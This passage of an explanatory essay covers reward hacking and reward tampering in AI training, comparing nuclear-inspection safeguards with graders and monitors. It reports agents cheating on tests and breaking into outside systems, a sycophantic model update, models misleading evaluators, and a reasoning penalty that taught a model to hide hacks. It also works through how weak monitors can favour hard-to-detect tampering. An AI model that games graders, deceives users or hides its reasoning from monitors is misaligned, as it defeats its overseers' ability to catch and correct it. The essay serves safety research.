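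The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. The July incident helps fill the gap the review identified, because no one had prompted or trained the agents to cheat for an experiment. It is less useful for estimating how often agents cheat. Uuk and colleagues also warn that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results, and a collection of well-known incidents has the same bias.

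### How OpenAI says it now protects its tests

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get through as tasks become more complex. It plans to use additional reward models to discourage cheating throughout training, although penalising cheating that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide it. The company will set thresholds for when misconduct during training requires staff to intervene.

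Most of OpenAI's other changes strengthen the barriers around a test. High-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network restrictions on the sandbox and another on the wider group of computers. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing shared services so that agents cannot escape through them. Decoys will help reveal intruders, and OpenAI's own models will regularly search for weaknesses. These measures would make it harder for an agent to reach the grader's code from its sandbox, but they would not have stopped agents from working out the flags, because the agents did that without leaving the test environment.

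OpenAI is also extending its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but it is easier to design a monitor for a known incident than for future ones.

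Earlier detection would also have achieved little if staff had again let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the 27 June alert would have had to pause the test, because they had already confirmed that the agents were communicating.

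## Why a secure channel can still reward the wrong thing

Suppose OpenAI's new barriers stopped every agent from reaching a grader or changing a score. An agent could still earn a high score for poor work if the grader judged it too generously.

### Three ways to raise a reading

An action can raise a reading by improving what the reading is meant to track, by changing something else the sensor responds to, or by altering the equipment or its data. Seals, signatures and attestation guard only against the third.

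For example, a floor-cleaning robot might be rewarded by a program that scores each picture from a camera for how clean the floor looks. The robot has three options, and the table shows what each is worth to the owner and the score it earns.

| Action | Worth to the owner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 10 | 8 |
| Hide the dirt under a rug | 2 | 10 |
| Alter the camera | 0 | 12 |

Cleaning earns a reward of only 8 because the program mistakes some worn patches for dirt. The rug covers both the dirt and the worn patches, so the floor looks spotless. A robot that alters the camera's output can send any number.

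Training favours the action with the highest score, which is altering the camera. The owner gets 0 instead of the 10 that cleaning would have provided, a loss of 10. If the owner then makes the camera impossible to alter, hiding the dirt scores highest. The owner gets 2, so the loss falls only from 10 to 8.

Securing the camera might not bring even that small improvement. If the robot hid the dirt in a ventilation duct that blew it back into every room, the result might be worth −5, leaving the owner worse off than with an unsecured camera.

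OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that learned from people's judgements of its behaviour. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The camera and the evaluators' feedback were both genuine. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

The boundary between misleading a sensor and tampering with it isn't always clear. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when a system changes the relationship between the facts that matter and what the reward program observes, beyond the range its designers intended. By this definition, a robot can acceptably change the camera's view by turning its head, but putting a picture in front of the lens is tampering, and pulling a rug over the dirt may be too. No seal on the camera would prevent the robot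 from moving the rug, and designers would have to anticipate that behavior to write a rule against it.

A sensor that nobody could mislead might still measure the wrong quantity. A robot rewarded for low readings on a perfect dirt meter would get that reward even if it scrubbed off the varnish along with the dirt. Everitt and colleagues accept that designers who prevent tampering still have the separate problem of specifying a good reward.

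Taking several measurements makes deception harder, but each one may be fooled separately. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes short programs about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three checks report the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. In one program, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass. A rock as hard as a diamond satisfies the hardness check, and the program has rewritten the code behind the other two.

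Protecting that code would expose the theft. But other objects in the collection shine like a diamond or have its name printed on them, so a thief who left three suitable decoys could pass every check without tampering with the code.

### When security is enough

A secure channel is enough if, of the actions still possible, the one with the highest reading is also the best for the goal. The reading doesn't have to be accurate. If hiding the dirt had scored 7, the robot would have cleaned the floor, even though the camera still scored a clean floor 2 points too low.

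When the condition fails, the loss is at most the amount by which the reading understates the value of the best action plus the amount by which it overstates the value of the chosen one. For the robot with a secure camera, that limit is 2 + 8 = 10, and the actual loss is 8. If a reading were never wrong by more than 1 point, a system that maximised it could lose at most 2 points.

However, the reading has to be that accurate for every action the system might choose, not just on average. The program might score 999 arrangements of a floor correctly and the thousandth far too highly, and training would favour the thousandth. Volkswagen's software and Iraq's undeclared programme both exploited gaps of this kind.

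Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that some loss is unavoidable whenever a task has more qualities than the grader measures. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't easily measure. In their version, an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities, and its behaviour depends partly on the grader and partly on what the developer really wants.

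Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to divide between an essay's accuracy and its clarity. The two matter equally, and each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best division is 5 units each. The grader measures only clarity. If the grader and the developer's real aims have equal influence on the system, it spends 8 units on clarity and 2 on accuracy, and total quality falls by about 5 per cent. If the grader has nine-tenths of the influence, the system spends 9.9 units on clarity and 0.1 on accuracy, and quality falls by about 23 per cent.

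Wang and Huang prove that there will be a loss, but not that it will be large. They acknowledge that the loss shrinks when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning might improve both clarity and accuracy. Their result is a good reason to expect some distortion from any grader, but estimating its size requires evidence about real systems.

### ChatGPT and its users' ratings

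In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward for a reply during training combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

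OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects in its account, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

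Nothing in the account suggests that anyone forged ratings or altered records. A person may press thumbs-up because a reply helped or because it was pleasant to read, and the button records both the same way. Checking that the raters were human would not have helped, because the unwanted signal came from real people. The company said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

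Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. One measure in such trials is the thumbs-up rating, so the trial partly checked the model against the same kind of signal used to train it. The company's other tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and later called this the wrong decision.

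ChatGPT's users also rate replies to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this encourages flattery more than independent rating does, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. An independent rater is less likely to hold that belief. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture.

### Wrong answers that people approved

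A rater who wants to reward correct answers may still fail to recognise a wrong one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse, using two small models (about 7 billion parameters each) on tasks with known answers.

One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The researchers trained the model in two ways. One used a reward model based on human judgements of the same task, and the other used a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbots.

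The other model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to run and test. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task. They had noticed that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
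|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

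Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

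The table records how people responded to the misleading answers, so the study is still useful evidence that people working to a time limit can approve convincing mistakes. But because the criticism is about how the models came to write those answers, the study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes a model produce more of these mistakes.

### Good answers that carry a bias

A bias can enter the data even when raters correctly choose the better answer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to respond in one of two ways when a request contained the words "can you". About half of its answers were helpful but kept mentioning "AI", and the rest gave poor or harmful advice without mentioning it.

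For each of 5,120 requests, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, rank four answers, then paired the best with the worst. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41.21 per cent of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12 per cent. Twenty people recruited through Prolific judged answers to about 1,000 requests, with similar results of 36.05 and 1.31 per cent.

The judges were rewarding the helpful advice. When GPT-4.1 compared answers that were similar apart from the term "AI", it favoured the one without it 79.4 per cent of the time. But the dataset recorded only which answer in each pair had won, and the reward model trained on it scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9 per cent of similar comparisons.

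The researchers then trained the original model to earn higher scores. The share of its answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4 per cent to 100 per cent. Even without this training, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. Choosing answers this way also amplified nine other biases that the researchers had built into models, including sexism, promotion of Nike and self-preservation.

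Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four others that favoured answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Choosing from more answers still increased the bias toward answers that mentioned AI, because most of the helpful answers did. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the bias stopped growing.

Nobody had tampered with the ratings, despite the paper's title, and the effect doesn't depend on the model knowing that it is in training. The researchers engineered the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether such links arise naturally. A natural link might be much weaker, but choosing the best of 16 still raised the share of biased answers from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent in a version where those answers were only slightly better. The biased dataset also raised the share in two models without the engineered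 link, though by less, from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other.

The remedies tested for this bias also limited how much the answers improved. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model greatly reduced the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking held the bias to 59 and 67 per cent. The resulting answers had win rates of only 64 and 70 per cent against the original model's, compared with over 90 per cent for a third design that let the bias reach 100 per cent.

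Another possible remedy is to add many pairs of similar answers to the dataset, one with "AI" and one without. The judge usually preferred the version without the word in such comparisons, so these pairs should have taught the reward model to do the same. But someone would first have to suspect that the word was a problem.

### What a secure channel makes possible

A secure channel makes it possible to correct mistakes. Suppose the robot's owner lifts the rug and finds the dirt. Because the camera's pictures are genuine, the owner can look back to see when the rug moved, then change the program to deduct 7 points whenever the rug moves. Hiding the dirt now scores 3, while cleaning scores 8. If the robot had altered the camera, the stored pictures might show a clean floor throughout, and the owner would have no reliable record of what happened.

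OpenAI's white lines were a correction of this kind. Its withdrawal of the flattering update also depended on authentic information, including user feedback, which revealed the problem within days. If the model had been able to write its own ratings, OpenAI would have had less reason to re-examine the update.

Securing the channel also often rules out the worst ways to earn reward. A robot that controls its own score has no reason to touch the floor. If its score depends on authentic camera images instead, it must at least make the floor look clean, and for many jobs the easiest way to do that is to clean it.

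However, genuine data alone do not reveal the error. In both cases someone used a second source of information. The owner lifted the rug and found the dirt, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that the ratings did not show, though the people in charge initially gave the testers' observations too little weight.

### Stronger optimisation

Each correction removes one false way to score well, but a more capable system may find others. Suppose 1 in 100 of the alternatives to cleaning scores higher than cleaning but is worse for the owner. A robot that tries 10 alternatives at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and trying 500 raises the chance to more than 99 per cent.

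Stronger training can also reverse a result that looked safe. In the standard mathematical model that Shapira and colleagues use, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of *e*^(*βr*) is higher among answers that agree than among those that correct the user.

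Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time and corrects it the other 80 per cent. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the answers that agree, nine in ten earn 0, but one in ten is charming and earns 3. Agreement therefore earns 0.3 on average, well below the reward for a correction.

| Strength of optimisation (*β*) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
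| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 58% |

A developer who tried this reward with weak optimisation would see flattery decline and might reasonably decide to optimise more strongly. At higher strengths, the few charming answers dominate, even though the ratings are the same in every row.

Strong optimisation is harmful only in some cases. Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual quiz questions and used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from a larger number increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The researchers instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, so the percentages don't show how often flattery scores higher in ordinary conversations.

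The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example above, it would be about 0.86 at a strength of 2. The paper derives this correction mathematically but does not test it. The correction requires a program to detect agreement, and the paper warns that a model trained against such a program may learn to exploit its errors as well.

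People also have to recognise bad work before they can correct the reward, and this becomes harder as systems do more. Wang and Huang point out that an AI agent with 10 tools can combine them in 45 pairs and one with 20 tools in 190, and many of these pairs may need their own checks. They conjecture, but have not proved, that beyond some level of capability a system will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. If they are right, a developer could have a complete and genuine record of a system's work and still be unable to find what was wrong with it.

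The channel may also not stay secure. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable system may get around most defences. OpenAI's agents got past newly rebuilt defences in July 2026.

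## Which protections carry over to AI reward and feedback

The seals and signature schemes used in nuclear inspection are designed for an opponent that is an organisation, owns the building, can plan ahead and has a lot to lose if inspectors catch it. An engineer who reuses them in AI training relies on the same assumptions, which fit some of the parties involved but not the system being trained.

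### Who the monitor is guarding against

Arms-control methods carry over most directly to the case of an outside auditor who doubts a company's account of its own training. The auditor is in much the same position as an IAEA inspector. The company owns the servers, can open them whenever it likes and has trade secrets to protect, but a court can fine it. Baker is optimistic about a related case, in which states check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI training. Baker expects the main difficulties to be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, provided researchers first develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. But these inspections would not detect a system that raises its own score during a training run that everyone knows about.

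A rater is more like a lorry driver, since both work for pay where the monitor can't see them. The prospect of losing the work deters cheating, and identity checks strengthen that deterrent because a dismissed rater can't easily open another account.

The system in training has no physical access to the developer's hardware, but it works inside the measuring channel. In coding tasks, the grader's server runs programs that the system wrote. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked entirely through software, so a seal or membrane on a server would not have detected them.

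Training can reinforce tampering without any intention to deceive, but newer models also reason about their graders. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario "metagaming", and found that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to evade a monitor deliberately. OpenAI warns that it may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning.

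### Attempts, punishment and response

According to Baker, the strongest monitoring system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but these systems together faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation. A training run, by contrast, can contain millions of scored attempts. If a system finds an exploit once in a million attempts, it will probably find it several times in a run of ten million.

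Punishment also works differently in training. The threat of sanctions can deter a government from ever cheating. For a system in training, a penalty is a low score that makes the same behaviour less likely next time, so it has an effect only after the monitor has caught that behaviour.

The developer can respond much more easily than the IAEA, which depends on the Security Council. It can stop a run, repair the grader and restore an earlier version of the model without anyone's consent, but it still has to decide to act. After the July attack, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

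The table applies these differences to each protection.

| Protection | What carries over | What fails, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | Hashes of the grader, tests and stored results reveal later changes, if the system can't alter the reference copies | An exploit of the running grader may change no file, and someone has to compare the hashes |
| Signatures | Signed rewards and ratings show which service or account issued them and that nobody has changed them since | The grader signs undeserved rewards too, and a system that controls the grader can get anything signed |
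| Jointly trusted instruments | A company and an auditor can agree on a grader, build it from the same source code and each check it | The system in training is not a party to the agreement, and joint design doesn't expose a flaw that both sides missed |
| Random inspection | People or a slower, better grader can recheck a sample chosen after the work is finished | Rechecking finds only what the second grader can recognise, and training may favour whatever it misses |
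| Key erasure | A security module can protect the signing key from someone who opens the server | The system attacks through software, so the sensors in the enclosure detect nothing |
| Attestation | It shows that the approved grader and tests loaded, and catches files altered beforehand | It says nothing about the quality of the tests or a later takeover, and a company that owns the server can extract the key, as *TEE.fail* showed |
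| Identity checks | They make it harder for one person or program to pose as many raters | A verified person can copy a chatbot's answers or sincerely prefer flattery |

Random inspection carries over better than most protections because the developer can recheck any piece of work at any time without permission. Its benefit depends on what the developer does after detecting tampering.

### Why a small chance of detection may not deter

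Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6. Tampering earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share *p* of attempts, the average reward for tampering is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

This is more than 0.6 only if *p* is below 0.2. A developer whose monitor catches 45 per cent of tampering might therefore conclude that tampering isn't worthwhile.

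But suppose there are ten ways to tamper. The monitor catches nine of them half the time, so each earns 0 on average. It catches the tenth only 5 per cent of the time, so that one earns 0.9 on average, which is more than honest work earns. If the system used all ten equally often, the monitor would catch 45.5 per cent of attempts, and tampering would earn an average of only 0.09. Training would still make the tenth method more common, because it adjusts each method according to what that method earned.

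The next table starts with a system that works honestly 90 per cent of the time and uses each of the ten methods 1 per cent of the time. The table applies the mathematical model from the flattery example to each option's average reward.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Honest work | Nine methods caught half the time | One method caught 5% of the time | Detections per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
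| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 46 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.5% | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% | 18% | 9 |
| 15 | 50% | Under 0.1% | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 18% | Under 0.1% | 82% | 41 |

At first, tampering falls by about half and detections fall by nine-tenths, so the monitor seems to be succeeding. By the last row, more than four in five attempts involve tampering, yet the monitor raises fewer alarms than it did at the start.

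As with seals, a reward signal's weakest point matters more than its average strength. But an intruder has to work out the best attack, while training can find it by trial and error.

A larger penalty would help. If the monitor catches a method 5 per cent of the time, a score of −7 for each detection brings the average reward for tampering down to 0.6, the same as for honest work. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest work, the average for that work falls to about 0.52, and the penalty has to be about −9 to make the two equal again. If the monitor flags honest work as often as it flags the hidden method, no penalty will make honest work score higher on average than tampering.

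The large number of attempts can also help the developer. If a system uses the hidden method 100 times, a monitor with a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one. Penalising a caught attempt lowers only that attempt's score, from 1 to −1. But if the developer stops the run, finds out how the method works and repairs the grader, the method no longer earns reward.

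This way of responding is closer to nuclear inspection, where one broken seal leads to an investigation. It also requires staff who can interpret the alarm. *Steering RL Training* shows how a developer might rehearse, by comparing ways to prevent reward hacking in an environment with a known loophole and using a run without the loophole as a baseline. But this tests a defence only against the planted loophole, and a long training run may turn up others.

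### A penalty that taught silence

The example has so far assumed that each method's chance of detection stays the same, but a penalty can also lower that chance by teaching the system to hide what the monitor looks for.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, so someone who searched the reasoning for them would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by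 the end.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The fall in hacking-related words would then come mostly from the model writing less about each hack, and only slightly from it mentioning fewer hacks.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though two runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

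Removing the direct penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models in which the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, had a similar effect. A model trained with this penalty learned to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning stayed closer to what the original model would have written.

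Developers should read the reasoning for warnings but keep those warnings out of the reward. They can still repair a task that the reasoning shows to be faulty. Such repairs will tend to remove the hacks that models discuss openly and leave the ones they don't mention, but they don't directly reward models for failing to mention hacks. Developers also need to be able to check the finished work without relying on the model's account of it, much as traffic police needed to see the lorry moving.

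### Can developers harden the sensors enough?

If penalties are unreliable, a developer might try to make tampering too difficult for any system. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely, so *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* proposes removing the agent's reason to tamper instead.

A small grid game illustrates this. An agent collects diamonds and rocks, and a movable word on the grid determines which of them earns reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks, so a standard agent pushes the word to make rocks count and then collects rocks. The alternative agent can consult the reward function directly, and it judges each plan by the version in force when it makes the plan. Diamonds count then, so a plan to switch the rule and collect rocks looks worthless. In the experiment, this agent left the rule alone and collected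 more diamonds than the standard agent, though it earned less reward.

The method removes only the motive to change the reward function. The agent might still deceive a sensor or influence the feedback that shapes the function. Everitt and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to systems that learn directly from rewards without predicting the results of their actions. Developers commonly train language models directly on rewards, so applying the method to them would take more than a minor adjustment.

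*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests hardening measurements by using many redundant sensors, having people try to defeat them, and enlisting other AI systems to help. The aim is to make tampering harder than the task itself. It would be enough if people could examine the recorded actions and observations afterwards and decide, by a very cautious standard, whether tampering might explain them, so the sensors would not have to classify every event.

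ARC also describes the less demanding aim of building sensors that nobody could tamper with by accident. Even these would help against blind trial and error, because training can't reinforce an exploit that a system never tries. They would help less against agents that look for exploits on purpose, as OpenAI's did in July. ARC hopes that something inside such a system would distinguish a deliberate attempt to tamper from an attempt to do the task, but it has not shown this.

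A commenter on ARC's post proposed a cryptographic defence for a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. The diamond would contain a tag with a secret key. A laser would repeatedly challenge the tag to prove that it held the key without revealing it, and the camera would record each reply. To fake the picture, an AI system would have to steal the key or reroute the signals in the time between two frames.

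Another participant in the same discussion thought it quite plausible that such methods, especially hardware that destroys its secrets when it detects an attack, could protect sensors even from attackers far more capable than people. The participant cautioned that someone must first attach the tag to the right thing, and that the hardware can destroy its secrets only if its own sensors detect the attack. Both participants wanted a solution to alignment that did not depend entirely on hardened sensors.

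ARC's post gives two reasons for the same caution. First, if a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a data centre's dataset, a system that took control of the data centre could erase any evidence of tampering. Second, if only physical defences stop the most capable systems from tampering, the world is vulnerable to any mistake in those defences. ARC adds that developers who keep improving their measurements might see good results for a long time before an abrupt and catastrophic failure.

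The two sides disagree about how capable an attacker a good defence could withstand, but neither would rely on the defence alone. The evidence so far supports Everitt and colleagues where a large, complicated system has to keep out an agent that can interact with it. OpenAI's agents got through a service that staff had just rebuilt, and the Los Alamos team defeated every seal it had studied. The case for hardening is better for a small device with a single job, because engineers can examine it thoroughly and give an attacker few ways to interact with it. Most graders give an attacker more ways to interact, because a coding grader has to run programs and a reward model has to accept almost any text.

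The tag also can't verify goals such as an honest answer or a clean floor. It can prove that a particular object is in view, but an honest answer isn't an object that can be tagged, and a robot can hide dirt under a rug without disturbing any tags.

### Tests that share a blind spot

More sensors help less if the same trick fools all of them. ARC illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes if, for a randomly chosen smaller number *a*, dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. With *a* = 2, the number 5 passes because 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 2, and 6 fails because 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 4.

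Every prime passes the Fermat test, but so do a few other numbers. Repeating the test with a different base *a* catches most of these. However, 561 (3 × 11 × 17), one of the rare Carmichael numbers, passes for every *a*. Repeating the test a thousand times would only make someone more confident in the wrong answer, as extra laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars would have done.

The rarity of false passes is little protection when a system is searching for something that passes. If someone asks an AI system for a large prime with some unusual property, and that property is much more common among Carmichael numbers than among primes, the search may well return a Carmichael number. A similar search could find an action that looks good on every sensor because it deceives them all.

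Mathematicians solved the problem with a different test that can tell primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC wants an equivalent for sensors, a way to tell from a model's internal calculations whether it predicts a good reading because the outcome is good or because something has tampered with the sensors. ARC's post gives a rough guess of 20 per cent for the chance that a general mathematical statement to this effect is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

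Practical versions exist but are imperfect. Besides the vault programs, Roger and colleagues built three datasets in which measurements can be false. A detector learns from simple cases where people know the measurements are right, then has to pick out the false ones among harder cases. Arms-control inspectors similarly test an instrument on a known radioactive source. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers wrote the tampering actions for the vault programs by hand, and a system under training pressure might find ones that are harder to detect.

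### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Most of the failures in these cases happened around the cryptography and left its mathematics intact. It is now less safe to assume that the mathematics will hold. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers.

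Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the affected algorithms or describe the methods, so nobody outside a small group can tell which seals, stations or processors depend on those algorithms. The two companies intend to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. Three days before the statement, eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had backed the American government's call for a faster transition.

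A mathematical break would let someone calculate a private key from the matching public key and forge signatures without going near the device. The security module's membrane would stay intact, and a valid reply would no longer show that nobody had copied the key. Every device that used the algorithm would be vulnerable at once. Old records would be too, because a forger could sign a false reading and date it ten years in the past. Archives that may one day serve as evidence therefore need a new signature or a trusted timestamp before forgery becomes practical.

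Moving to newer algorithms reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that such an attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green calls this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacement algorithms. The exception, he says, would be if AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends.

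A developer protecting rewards from its own system depends less on signatures than a treaty organisation does. Seismic data have to cross a suspect's territory, but the developer controls both ends of the channel and can send rewards over a connection the system can't reach. The system then couldn't insert a false reward even if it could forge the signature. But the developer now has to consider that the model in training may be good at finding mathematical weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, to stop the models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography.
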